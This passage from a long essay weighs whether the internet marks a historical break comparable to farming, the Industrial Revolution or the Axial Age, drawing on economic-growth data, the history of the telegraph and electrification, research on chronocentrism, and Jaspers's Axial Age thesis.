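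The oldest population figures are so rough that they hardly count as data. Growth from 10,000 people to half a million over 1.25 million years means one doubling about every 221,000 years, almost exactly the doubling time of Hanson's hunting mode. His figure for that mode therefore depends almost entirely on two of these estimates.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel looked at the later figures in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020). He mainly examined the rival theory that growth has sped up continuously as the economy got bigger, and he found very little support for it. He traced a widely used set of population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a 1978 book. Hanson's figures for those millennia come from the same book, by way of DeLong.

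Garfinkel accepted that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thought the evidence fitted a one-off change at least as well as a long acceleration. This is also a problem for Hanson's view that there has been a series of transitions, because it leaves only one that is well documented.

David Roodman, who had built a model of accelerating growth for Open Philanthropy, replied in the discussion of Garfinkel's review. He agreed that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may be no better than arguing in words. But he objected to the common practice of judging such theories by drawing a curve through the data and treating whatever is left over as random error. Any curve passes that test, he wrote, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline. His own model treats chance as part of growth, so a plague in one century lowers the starting point for the next. This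 let him calculate how surprising the real history would be under that model. Hanson's fit is the kind Roodman objected to, and Hanson noted that it left out swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years.

Holden Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been far faster than anything before it, whether it accelerated steadily or entered a new mode. Tom Davidson argues in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* that even someone who trusts no model knows that growth has sped up a great deal in the past, and should give some probability to its happening again. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on a particular date or doubling time.

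### The thresholds of big history

David Christian, the historian who coined the name *big history* for accounts that run from the Big Bang to the present, has a much longer list of eight "thresholds". He defines a threshold as a point at which the right ingredients, under the right conditions, produce something more complex. The eight are the Big Bang, the first stars, the heavier chemical elements, the solar system, life, humans, farming, and the modern world of fossil fuels.

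Life began nearly 4 billion years ago. The three most recent thresholds fall within roughly the last 200,000 to 300,000 years, and the latest two within about the last 12,000. Either history has sped up enormously, or people notice more in the periods closest to their own.

There is good reason to suspect the second. Christian has no threshold between the first life and the first humans, a period in which a biologist would count several. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry placed several of their major transitions there, including cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, and multicellular animals and plants.

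Kurzweil tried to answer this worry in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by pooling fifteen lists of great events by different authors. He plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, and the gaps shrank steadily towards the present. But the way events are chosen can produce the same pattern. If someone picks one great event from the last ten years, one from the ninety years before that, one from the nine hundred before that, and so on, the gaps will shrink about tenfold at each step towards the present, whatever happened. The same method would have produced the same pattern in 1500. Fifteen authors living at about the same time look back from the same point in history, so their agreement does not remove the problem.

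Some of the crowding of major events near the present must be real, though. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about half of all people ever born were born in the last 2,000 years, and more people should produce more inventions and upheavals. The change to fossil fuels also shows up in measurements of energy and population, which don't rely on memory. Recent events without that kind of support deserve more suspicion, and the internet is among the most recent.

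The three lists have little in common. Jaspers does not count farming as a separate beginning, and neither Hanson nor Christian includes the Axial Age. Only the scientific and industrial change of the last few centuries appears in all three. In *Origin Story* (2018), Christian added a possible ninth threshold, but it was a sustainable world order, which he placed in the future and marked with a question mark.

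### If breaks recur

If the network belongs to one of these series, it can't be called unrepeatable, and probably can't be called unequalled. It could still be irreversible, as the shift from hunting to farming was for the world as a whole.

The number of further breaks to expect depends on which list of past breaks is used. Jaspers's last three beginnings lie a little over 2,000 years apart, so the people Kelly imagined looking back from three thousand years ahead would probably have seen one more. Hanson's pattern cannot continue for long. Applying his rule a second time gives an economy that doubles every one to three hours, which is absurd for anything that people have to build. Hanson expected growth to run into physical limits within a few decades of the next change. Vinding, in *The future of growth*, calculates that turning all the ordinary matter in the galaxy outside the stars into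 new stars, and capturing their energy, would sustain growth of 2.3% a year for only about 50 more years.

A series of transitions has to end eventually, and two or three past cases are too few to show whether another will follow. They do give some reason to expect one, since a farmer in 4000 BCE or a mill owner in 1850 would have been wrong to think he was living through the last great change.

Jaspers's remark about humanity taking its second breath as a whole suggests one way the present could be an exception. When the cities of the Indus valley declined, people in Mesopotamia and Egypt carried on. If a civilisation that includes everyone failed, nobody outside it would be left to carry on, and the present transition could be the last in the series.

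## The view that the great break came earlier

Someone who thinks history contains several great transitions may still believe that one of them, now over, matters far more than the rest. On this view, the planetary computing system is a sequel to changes that began with steam or electricity and had transformed daily life in rich countries before anyone owned a home computer.

### Gains that could happen only once

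Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, makes the fullest case for this view in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). In *The end of economic growth*, a Prospect essay on the same argument, he divides economic history into four phases: almost no growth until 1770, slow growth until 1870, very fast growth until 1970, and slower growth since. He thinks the century of very fast growth was unrepeatable because so many of its achievements "could happen only once".

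Running water is a good example of a change that can happen only once. Gordon has cited an estimate that a North Carolina housewife in 1885 walked 148 miles a year to fetch water and carried 35 tons of it, or about 90 kilograms a day. A tap ended that work. First Things' *Slow Grow* quotes his book on electric light, which replaced striking a match with flicking a switch, and on the electric lift, which let cities grow upwards. The economist John Kay imagines a woman born when Disraeli was prime minister who lived to see Edward Heath in office in the 1970s. In her lifetime, cars and aircraft replaced horse-drawn transport, and doctors learned to cure most infectious diseases.

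Gordon supports these examples with US figures. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.8% a year from 1920 back to 1870, 2.8% from 1920 to 1970, and 1.6% from 1970 to 2014. At 2.8% it quadruples in fifty years, and at 1.6% it slightly more than doubles. He also estimates how much growth is left after accounting for longer schooling and more machinery. Economists call this remainder total factor productivity growth and use it as a rough measure of innovation. It averaged about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and about 0.6% from 1970 to 1994. It recovered to about 1% in the decade to 2004, which he credits to computers and the web, then fell to 0.4%.

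These figures fit the special century less neatly than the taps and lifts do. Output per hour grew hardly faster in the first half of that century than it did after 1970. The boom came after 1920, some forty years after Edison's light bulb and more than thirty after the first petrol cars. Gordon attributes the delay partly to the decades that inventions take to spread and improve. If he is right, slow growth soon after an invention is weak evidence that the invention is minor.

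Gordon's claim is stronger than Kelly's remark about a first wiring, because many of the gains he describes have a limit. Around 1880, about one in five American babies died before their first birthday, compared with one in fifty in 1970. That fall of 180 deaths per thousand births cannot be repeated, because only 20 per thousand were left. Heating has a limit too, because people don't want a room to get warmer once it is comfortable.

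Life expectancy at birth, which Gordon says rose from 45 to 72, has no such obvious ceiling. Limits on old gains also don't rule out new ones. An economist in 1870 could have correctly observed that railways could replace the stagecoach only once, but he would have been wrong to conclude that growth would slow over the next hundred years.

Gordon has a second reason for pessimism. A review by the economist William Nordhaus in The New York Review of Books, summarised in First Things' *Rise and Fall of Growth*, separates the once-only changes from what Gordon calls "headwinds", such as an ageing population, rising inequality and the end of the long expansion in schooling. The more of the slowdown these headwinds explain, the weaker it is as evidence that the great inventions are behind us.

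His evidence also comes from the United States, while Kelly's claim is about the whole planet. In 1970 most homes in China and India had no tap. Much of humanity got the one-time gains later, and some villages got mobile phones before running water.

### Smil's half-century and Shalizi's singularity

Vaclav Smil, who studies energy at the University of Manitoba, dates the break earlier because he looks at when people made the inventions rather than when the inventions affected the economy. In *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005), he calls the years from 1867 to 1914 the greatest watershed in human history since settled farming. The 1870s brought dynamite, the telephone and the light bulb. The 1880s, which he considers the peak, brought power stations, electric motors, steam turbines, cars and cheap aluminium.

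P2P Foundation's *Creating and Transforming the Twentieth Century Through Technical Innovations*, a review of this book and its sequel, recounts a thought experiment in which aliens observe the earth from far away. They might well notice electric light and radio, which both date from Smil's half-century, but would be unlikely to notice our art or religion. This test, however, favours things that send signals into space. The aliens could not detect the Axial Age, or the optical fibre on the seabed that now carries nearly all data between continents.

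Fertiliser provides a better argument for Smil's dates. In 1913 the German firm BASF opened the first factory to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, using a process Fritz Haber had demonstrated four years earlier. Smil has estimated that by the end of the century about two-fifths of humanity depended on the process for food. The change is irreversible in practice, because people could not abandon it without mass starvation, and nobody can yet make as strong a case for the internet.

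The network also runs on Smil's inventions, since steam turbines still generate much of the electricity that data centres use. But this dependence is weak evidence that the network is merely a late effect of those inventions. The inventors of the 1880s depended on farmers for food, and few people would conclude that electricity was merely a late effect of farming.

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short post on his website, Bactra, that the singularity has already happened. Writers about the future use *singularity* for a point at which technology changes so fast that people living before it cannot foresee life after it. Shalizi says that we call this singularity the Industrial Revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it was "over by the close of 1918".

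He goes through the features people expect of a singularity and finds each of them in that period. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, old limits of space and time disappeared, and people embraced a fusion with machines. Markets and bureaucracies were vast, inhuman systems that processed information and controlled people.

Those systems are the part of Shalizi's list that poses the most difficulty for Kelly. When millions of people buy and sell in a market, prices reflect far more than any one of them knows. Kelly described the web learning from clicks in much the same way. If that is enough for a new kind of mind, one existed before computers did. But markets and bureaucracies are far older than the nineteenth century, so Shalizi needs to add that their scale was new then.

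His closing date of 1918 is harder to defend, because most of the world's people still worked the land then and few outside the rich countries had electricity. Brad DeLong, the economist whose population figures Hanson used, adopts the idea but extends the period. His *As Cosma Shalizi Says the Singularity* describes one stage from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and another from 1870 to 2010 that set the pattern for the future. That would put the birth of the web inside the great break. Shalizi introduces his theory as a "semi-crank pet notion", and it works better as a challenge to people who place the singularity in the future than as a way of dating the past.

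### The first network to circle the earth

The Victorians carried out Kelly's first wiring of a planet, if the phrase is taken literally. A lasting telegraph cable joined Europe and North America in 1866. Other cables reached India in 1870 and Australia in 1872, and a line across the Pacific completed a circuit of the globe in 1902.

The journalist Tom Standage compared the telegraph with the internet in *The Victorian Internet* (1998). In a passage on a CUNY website, he calls the telegraph the greatest revolution in communications since the printing press. He argues that sending messages across the world almost instantly was new in kind, whereas the internet only did it faster and for more people. The book blog Dr. Pat Reads (2015) quotes his conclusion that if any generation bore the "full, bewildering, world-shrinking brunt" of such a revolution, it was not ours.

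Transmission times support him, at least if we count the time saved. Before the cable opened on 28 July 1866, news took ten days on average to cross the Atlantic by mail steamer, according to VoxEU's *How information frictions affect trade and price patterns*. The new cable carried about eight words a minute, so a twenty-word message took two and a half minutes, which was nearly 6,000 times faster. A signal now crosses in about a thirtieth of a second, roughly another 4,500 times faster. The two improvements are almost equal as ratios, but the first saved about ten days and the second less than three minutes.

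A merchant waiting to hear a price benefits from saving days but hardly at all from saving the last few minutes. For machines, the proportional reduction in delay matters more. Opening a web page can take a hundred exchanges between a phone and various servers, which would last over four hours if each took two and a half minutes. Faster communication therefore made possible a use that no telegraph could have had. Telegraphy was also expensive at first, when the cable company charged £20 for a message of up to twenty words, about half a year's wages for an English farm labourer.

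People in the 1850s described the telegraph much as Kelly later described the web. In Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The House of the Seven Gables* (1851), a character marvels that electricity has made the globe "a vast head, a brain, instinct with intelligence". When the first Atlantic cable worked for a few weeks in 1858, Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick wrote that old prejudices and hostilities could no longer exist, but the American Civil War began less than three years later. Publishers Weekly's review of Standage's *The Victorian Internet* treats the book as a cautionary tale about such hopes.

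Friedrich Nietzsche was more careful, describing the press, the machine, the railway and the telegraph as premises with a "thousand-year conclusion" in a remark quoted on the blog Making Light. The internet pioneer Vint Cerf (2018) wrote in a mailing-list post, *Early Internet history*, that the telegraph attracted the same hype as the internet did between 1995 and 2000. But similar hype is poor evidence of similar importance, since people also get excited about inventions that have little effect.

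Trade records give firmer evidence. The economist Claudia Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, collected cotton prices, shipments and news reports from newspapers of the 1860s. Before the cable, a New York merchant had to guess what cotton would fetch in England from news ten days old. LSE Business Review's *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (2018) describes her example of a rise in English demand that did not affect the New York market until a steamship brought the news on 9 October. Prices and exports then both rose.

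After the cable opened, the price gap across the Atlantic narrowed and became steadier. Exports grew on average and also varied more, because merchants could respond to changes in demand. The Civil War had ended only the year before, so exports would probably have recovered somewhat anyway, which makes the narrower price gap the more convincing result. Steinwender estimates the gain from the cable at around 8% of the trade's annual value, which is large for faster news alone. But it is a one-time increase in one trade, and far smaller than the changes Gordon and Hanson have in mind.

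The obvious reply to Standage is that the telegraph only carried messages and could not store, search or calculate with them. A phone, by contrast, can find a page that a stranger wrote ten years ago and work out a route through a city its owner has never visited.

But the telegraph system included people, who did store and calculate. From 1861, Robert FitzRoy's office in London received weather readings by wire from stations around the coast. Clerks recorded the readings, FitzRoy used them to judge where a gale was likely, and the office telegraphed warnings to the ports. The network sensed part of the planet, processed the data and acted on the result. Kelly counts human minds as parts of his Machine, so he can't easily exclude the clerks from the telegraph system Standage describes.

 

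He could answer that in the present system machines do this work without a clerk, and that this is new in kind. That answers Standage's argument, but it moves the break from the wiring of the planet to the automatic handling of information, which began with the electronic computers of the 1940s. Bratton's mid-century date for the system would then seem more accurate than Kelly's. Times Higher Education's *19th-century cyberspace* (1998), a review of Standage, adds a fair warning that such prehistories always carry the comforting message that nothing is really new.

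### Whether anyone can date the Industrial Revolution

All these writers assume that the earlier break was real and that they know roughly when it happened. England has the best records for testing this, but economists who use them disagree by centuries about when the break happened.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870 from wages and population. When land is fixed, more workers means less land for each, so wages fall unless productivity rises. In its simplest form their equation is

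w = φ − αl + a

Here w, l and a are the logarithms of the real wage, the number of workers and productivity, and φ is a constant. The number α measures how strongly extra workers push wages down. To estimate it, they compare wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s, before and after the Black Death. They assume that the plague struck for reasons unrelated to the economy and that it caused most of the change in wages and population between those decades. Their estimate is 0.70, so a 1% fall in the number of workers raised wages by about 0.7%. Any change in wages not due to population must then come from productivity.

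By 1630 England had returned to almost the same wages and population as in 1300, which implies no lasting gain in productivity over three centuries. After that, wages and population began to rise together. The method puts the most likely start of growth at 1600, but gives only a 60% probability that growth began before 1640 and a 73% probability that it began before 1680.

Bouscasse and colleagues set the date of the second break, 1810, in advance to represent the Industrial Revolution, rather than estimating it. The size of the break depends heavily on how they treat land. In their simple model, productivity grows by 19% a decade after 1810. In their preferred model, which allows for coal and steam reducing the need for pasture and firewood, it grows by 5%. As they revised the paper, the date of the first break stayed at 1600, but the growth rate for the two centuries after it fell from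 4% a decade in the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) to 3% in their 2023 draft and 2% in the final version.

Older work started from estimates of output. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered earlier estimates of growth during the Industrial Revolution, which implied that Britain was already fairly rich by 1750. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later estimated yearly output from 1270, using farm accounts, customs records and similar sources. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted trends to those figures, and Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, extended the account back to the Domesday survey of 1086.

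| Estimate | What grew | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bouscasse and colleagues | Productivity | None before 1600; about 0.2% to 1800; about 0.5% from 1810 to 1860 |
| Crafts and Mills | Output per person | 0.03% before 1663; 0.84% to 1707; 0.27% to 1822; 1.03% to 1913 |
| Broadberry | Output per person | 0.13% from 1086 to 1700; 0.48% from 1700 to 1870 |

Output per person and productivity are different things, so the rows need not match. But the dates are uncertain even within one set of figures. Crafts and Mills chose their break dates by eye, using Broadberry's account as a guide. They mention that another team used the same series, extended to 2011, allowed for two breaks, and found them in 1582 and 1853. Broadberry doubts that faster growth was the main change. He thinks the Industrial Revolution had more to do with avoiding years when the economy shrank.

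Coal helps to explain the disagreement. Figures that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce from the historian Tony Wrigley show coal use in England and Wales rising twelvefold between 1560 and 1700 and twentyfold between 1700 and 1850. Annual growth therefore barely sped up, from about 1.8% to 2%. But coal's share of all energy rose from a tenth in 1560 to half in 1700 and over nine-tenths in 1850. One could reasonably date the break to the sixteenth century, when the change started, or to the nineteenth, when it affected the whole economy.

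Total energy use rose more than tenfold between 1700 and 1850, so the Industrial Revolution was real despite the uncertainty. But the uncertainty does weaken the claim that the great break is over. A change that took two or three centuries in one country may still be unfolding across the world, with the network as part of it.

### What output can miss

Defenders of the network can also object that Gordon measures output, which is the wrong measure of a change in kind. A free encyclopedia adds almost nothing to national income, however many people read it. Gordon has a good answer on living standards, because the same statistics missed much of the benefit of clean water and lower child mortality. Correcting them might make his special century look even better.

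But the answer doesn't address Kelly's main claim that a new kind of thinking has appeared. That claim could be true even if Gordon is right that growth will never again be as fast as it was between 1920 and 1970.

Printing shows that a technology can arrive long before any effect on productivity is measurable. William Caxton set up his press in Westminster in 1476, but an economist in 1590 with perfect records of wages and population would have found no sign that printing had made England more productive. Bouscasse and colleagues list printing, and the literacy that came with it, among several possible causes of the growth that began around 1600, though they can't show which of them mattered.

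## The view that history has no such breaks

Economists disagree by centuries about when the Industrial Revolution began, which suggests that there may be no break to date. Change may be continuous, and people may divide it into ages for convenience. Few writers defend this as a general doctrine. The case for it comes from historians who study how periods got their names, psychologists who ask people which events matter most, and historians of technology who care more about use than invention.

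### How periods get their names

The idea of modern times arose long after the period began. The German historian Reinhart Koselleck (2004), in *Futures Past*, reports that the first known use of *Neuzeit*, the German word for the modern age, dates from 1870. The word became established about four centuries after the start of the period it names.

The Middle Ages also got their name late, and from people who disliked them. In the fourteenth century the poet Petrarch, who admired ancient Rome, wanted a term for the period between Rome and himself, which he considered barbarous. Cellarius divided history into ancient, medieval and new in a textbook of 1685. Protestants drew a line at Luther because they believed he had restored the gospel and opened the last age before the end of the world. The historian Leopold von Ranke told his students that the three-part division had no inherent basis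 and no advantage, but he always used it himself.

Koselleck also quotes the philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder, who wrote that everything that changes has its own measure of time, so that innumerable different times exist at any one moment. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt that history divides into periods. Languages, farming methods and communication networks don't change in step, so a date that marks a break in one will not fit the others. Docupedia's *Moderne* notes that historians still disagree about whether the modern era began around 1500 or around 1800.

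All this weakens Kelly's appeal to the judgement of later ages. Jaspers named the Axial Age more than 2,000 years after it ended, and the historian Steven Shapin has denied that the Scientific Revolution was a single event. If people three thousand years from now rank the birth of the network beside those two, their ranking will partly reflect what they want from the past.

But an event can be real even if it was named much later. English writers began to use the name "Black Death" only centuries after the plague had killed a third or more of the population. The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that some true descriptions of an event can only be given later. Nobody in 1618, for example, could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun.

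Koselleck's own evidence includes a period that people recognized at the time. Those who lived through the French Revolution quickly began to speak of a *neueste Zeit*, or "newest time". When critics complained that the historian Arnold Heeren had not started a new period with the Revolution, he replied that it was too early, and that perhaps the historians of the twentieth century would draw such a line. Many of them did, at about the point his critics had wanted.

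Koselleck coined the term *Sattelzeit*, or "saddle period", for the transition around 1800. Julia Angster, a historian at Mannheim, argues that other historians turned this tool for studying concepts into a supposed epoch. She thinks the term is now useful for understanding West German historians of the 1970s but does not define a real period. She may be right about the label, but real changes still happened around that time, such as France's abolition of its monarchy.

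Michel Foucault made a related complaint about philosophers who write about their own time. In a 1983 interview with Gérard Raulet, reprinted in *Politics, Philosophy, Culture*, he said that one of the most harmful habits of modern thought is to treat the present as a moment of rupture, completion or returning dawn, and he admitted that he had the habit himself. He said we should have the modesty to accept that our time is "not the unique or fundamental or irruptive point in history".

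Defenders of continuity can't cite Foucault in support, though. He had written in *The Order of Things* (1966) that a discontinuity broke the last years of the eighteenth century. When Raulet asked him about the theory that reason took one wrong turn in history, he answered that he saw endless branchings, some with considerable consequences but none unique. He also called the present a time like any other, then corrected himself and called it "a time which is never quite like any other". His modesty about the present therefore counts against the claim that the network's birth is unequalled, but hardly at all against the claim that it is a break.

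### The pull of the present

In *On Chronocentrism* (1974), the sociologist Jib Fowles used the word "chronocentrism" to name the conviction that one's own age matters most and that all others look minor beside it. Tom Standage, who compared the telegraph with the internet, defines it as the egotism of a generation that thinks it stands at a turning point (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Chronocentrism*).

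Psychologists have since measured something close to it. Liu, Goldstein-Hawes and colleagues (2005), in *Social representations of events and people in world history across 12 cultures*, asked people in six Asian and six Western samples to name the most important events in world history and the most influential people of the last thousand years. More than two-thirds of the answers came from the past hundred years. Liu, Paez and colleagues (2009), in *Representing World History in the 21st Century*, repeated the survey between 2003 and 2006 with about 1,580 university students in 12 other countries. On average, 72% of the events and 78% of the people they named were from the past century. The pattern held in China and India, which have ancient civilisations, and in East Timor, which became a state in 2002.

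A century is only 2% of the roughly 5,000 years since writing began. Counting births gives recent centuries more weight, but the Population Reference Bureau's estimates still put fewer than one in ten of all births in the twentieth century. By either measure, the students gave the recent past far more than its share. They also reacted strongly to the news. In four of the six samples where students named both men, they rated George W. Bush, then the American president, more negatively than Hitler.

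Some of the excess may be justified, since the twentieth century contained the deadliest war in history. The students most often named the Second World War, which had ended about sixty years earlier, before most of their parents were born. This is a bias towards the recent past, which is weaker than a belief that one's own lifetime is the turning point in history.

*Things learned in early adulthood are remembered best* (Rubin, Rahhal and Poon, 1998) reviews evidence that older adults place the most important world events in the years when they were 10 to 30. Jonathan Koppel and Dorthe Berntsen found that people expect the same of others, according to The New Republic. When they asked how old someone is likely to be when the most important public event of their lifetime takes place, about 80% chose an age between 11 and 30. The timing of wars and inventions doesn't depend on any one person's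 age, so in a life of 80 years the expected share would be about a quarter.

Kelly was born in 1952, so this bias should have led him to choose a turning point between 1963 and 1983, when he was between 11 and 30. Those years included the moon landings and the first personal computers. He instead chose the web, which reached the general public when he was past 40. His job is a more likely source of bias, since he spent the 1990s editing a magazine about digital technology.

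The claim that every generation has thought itself at a turning point is also doubtful. Koselleck describes medieval chroniclers who continued their histories up to their own day without supposing that a new age had begun. They expected nothing fundamentally new before the end of the world. Many did think they lived in the last age, which would also make their time special.

The sense of living in a new kind of time spread widely only in the eighteenth century. In *The Temporalisation of Concepts*, Koselleck offers the general hypothesis that to experience modern times was also to experience time itself as new. People may have begun to say so because the world had begun to change noticeably within a single lifetime, in which case their belief was partly an accurate observation.

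Some claims would be true even if everyone shared the bias. Every August, supporters of several football clubs are sure their club will win the league, and one group is usually right. The comparison is slightly too favorable to Kelly, because a league must have a winner but history need not have a greatest turning point. The bias makes a person's conviction weaker evidence for a claim, which affects how probable the claim is overall. It doesn't affect evidence that anyone can check, such as how many people are online.

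### Technology in use

The historian David Edgerton objects to the idea that technologies arrive at all. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he argues that most histories of technology are histories of invention and give a false picture of what people used. The German army invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with more than half a million horses as well as tanks and aircraft. Around 2000, the world made about 100 million bicycles a year, more than twice the number of cars.

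Edgerton also says we should judge how much a technology matters by comparing it with what people would otherwise have used. The economic historian Robert Fogel did this for American railways in 1964. He estimated that in 1890 the extra cost of moving the country's freight by canal, river and wagon instead would have been less than 5% of national income. A fair test of the internet would likewise compare it with the telephone, the fax machine and the post.

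This is a good corrective to dates based on inventions, including Kelly's talk of a birth. But old technology can survive beside new technology that is changing the world. The German army relied on horses because it was short of lorries and fuel, and within a generation hardly any major army used horses on that scale. Edgerton's comparison can also show that a technology had a very large effect. Smil's figures imply that much of humanity would go hungry without factory-made ammonia.

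The best-documented case of slow adoption is electric power in American factories. In 1899, twenty years after Edison's light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power used to drive factory machinery, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990). David wrote that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", adapting the economist Robert Solow's remark about computers.

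The delay came from the way factories worked. A single steam engine drove a whole production line, according to History News Network's account of David's argument. The engine turned a long shaft, usually near the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Some owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft, which gained them little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter factories on one floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But the change often required a new building, and few owners would abandon a sound one while it still made money.

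Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, give the horsepower of American factory equipment by census year. Dividing the power of the electric motors by the total shows how gradually they spread:

| Year | Electric motors (million horsepower) | All factory power (million horsepower) | Motors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 5% |
| 1904 | 1.5 | 13.0 | 12% |
| 1909 | 4.6 | 18.1 | 25% |
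| 1919 | 15.6 | 28.4 | 55% |
| 1925 | 25.1 | 34.4 | 73% |
| 1929 | 33.8 | 41.1 | 82% |

Devine (1983) gives a slightly lower share for 1929, about 78%, and notes that this was 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

Nobody could say which year electricity arrived, but factories in 1929 had different layouts, machines and sources of power from those in 1899, and more than twice as much horsepower per worker.

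The slow spread also ended in an abrupt rise in productivity growth. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that total factor productivity, the measure of innovation that Gordon uses, grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. At those rates, productivity rose more in the ten fast years (over 60%) than in the thirty slow ones (at most 35%). David and Wright call the change a "remarkable discontinuity" and link it to electrification. Everything Edgerton and David write about slow use is therefore compatible with a break in the rate of growth, though the break came decades after the invention.

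The internet has spread at a similar pace. Electric motors rose from 12% of factory power in 1904 to 73% in 1925, and internet users rose from 15% of humanity in 2005 to 76% in 2026, a gain of 61 percentage points in 21 years in both cases. The match is partly luck, since one figure measures horsepower in a single country and the other counts people across the world. David (1989) warned that the analogy between the computer and the dynamo has many limits if taken literally. Still, the comparison suggests that Kelly was writing early in the network's use, when a history like Edgerton's would have had little to record.

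The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the lesson of electrification to artificial intelligence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing new methods from making useful products, and both from adoption, which is slower. People have to learn new habits, and firms have to reorganise, before a better method changes much outside the laboratory. They therefore expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades, but not to be small, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

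The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems that take over AI research and surpass people within a few years. Its reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argues that many workers had begun using chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise anything. This is a fair point about adoption but a weaker one about effects, because factory owners who attached electric motors to their old drive shafts had also adopted electricity, yet they gained little until they reorganised their factories.

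Later in 2025, members of both camps published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system that could match people at practically everything, and that such a system would not be normal if it came into use soon. They still disagree, largely about whether and when that will happen. The history of electric power can't settle that question. Factories changed slowly because people had to work out how to redesign them, and electric motors couldn't help with that. To the extent that AI can do the redesigning, the forty-five years from the first factory motor to 1929 are a poor guide to how long the change will take.

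## Whether the Axial Age and the Scientific Revolution were real breaks

Kelly ranks the Machine with the Axial Age and the birth of modern science. Some scholars think those two turning points exist mainly in the minds of later historians, and if they are right, his comparison means little.

### Jaspers's four claims

Jaspers's thesis about the Axial Age combines four claims, any of which could be false while the others were true. He held that the new religions and philosophies arose at about the same time, between 800 and 200 BCE, and independently in China, India and the West (in which he included Iran, Palestine and Greece). He thought they had the same content, since people in each region became aware of existence as a whole and of their own limits, and looked for liberation or redemption. He also thought the effect had lasted, because we still think in the categories of that age and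 live by the religions that began in it.

*Sociology's missed opportunity* (Halton, 2017) shows that the Scottish folklorist John Stuart-Glennie published a full theory of the Axial Age in 1873, although Jaspers believed that earlier scholars had noticed the pattern only in passing. Stuart-Glennie called the change the Moral Revolution and placed it in the sixth century BCE or, in a later essay, between 550 and 450. He thought that religions of outward custom then gave way to religions of conscience from China to Italy. He saw this as one phase in a long struggle towards a true understanding of nature, which science would complete, rather than as the pivot of all history. He counted Christianity and Islam as later products of the same change.

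Jaspers and Stuart-Glennie both started from the traditional dates of the same few teachers, so their agreement is weaker than independent confirmation, even though Jaspers had never heard of Stuart-Glennie. It shows that anyone who compares those dates will notice a cluster, but it doesn't show what the cluster means.

### Timing and contact

Jaspers's Axial Age lasted six hundred years, which is a long time for events to count as simultaneous. His list of Greeks runs from Homer to Archimedes, who lived about as far apart in time as Copernicus and ourselves. The prophet Zoroaster may not belong in the period. Many scholars of ancient Iran place him before 1000 BCE, because the language of his hymns resembles that of the oldest Indian hymns.

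Later writers have moved the boundaries to suit the thinkers they wanted to include. *A Systematic Assessment of “Axial Age” Proposals Using Global Comparative Historical Evidence* (Mullins, Hoyer and colleagues, 2018) compares the dates that prominent authors give. On average, the age begins in 770 BCE and ends in 110 BCE, close to Jaspers's dates. But one team confines it to the two centuries after 500 BCE, while the historian Lewis Mumford dates it from 600 BCE to 650 CE, a period more than six times as long.

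The end date is especially awkward because it excludes Jesus and Muhammad, although more than half of the people now alive are Christians or Muslims. Jaspers left both out because he wanted an axis of history that people of any faith could accept, unlike Hegel's, which was the coming of Christ. The philosopher Eric Voegelin objected that Jaspers could give 800 to 200 BCE its special rank only by denying the same rank to earlier and later religious upheavals, whose participants had also believed they were living through something momentous.

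Contact between the regions matters as much as the dates. Suppose each of five regions was equally likely to have its breakthrough at any time in the 3,000 years before the Common Era, and none influenced another. The chance that all five would fall within 600 years of each other is about 1 in 150. But if Iran, Palestine and Greece influenced each other and we count them as one region, leaving three, the chance rises to about 1 in 10. Even that is too low, since scholars chose which thinkers to count after seeing the dates.

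The evidence for contact among those three is strong. From the late sixth century BCE, one Persian empire ruled Judea, the Greek cities on the coast of modern Turkey, and land as far east as the Indus. Judeans had lived in exile in Babylon before that, and according to Greek tradition, Pythagoras studied in Egypt and Babylon. Of the five regions, only China still looks plausibly isolated.

This damages Jaspers's argument much more than Kelly's, because Kelly's requires a large and lasting change but doesn't require that the breakthroughs happened separately.

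### Coding the ancient world

Mullins and colleagues tried to test the rest of the thesis with Seshat: Global History Databank, a database on hundreds of past societies. They took the five regions that Jaspers named (China, India, Iran, Israel-Palestine and Greece) and added five that scholars seldom call axial (Egypt, Turkey, Italy, Cambodia and Japan). They followed all ten from 2000 BCE to 1000 CE.

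They looked for twelve traits that writers on the Axial Age treat as signs of it. Seven concern beliefs and ideals:

- Wrongdoers face punishment in this life or the next.
- Religion or philosophy sets moral rules.
- People should look after one another's welfare.
- All-knowing gods care about morality.
- Rulers are not gods.
- Elites and commoners are equals.
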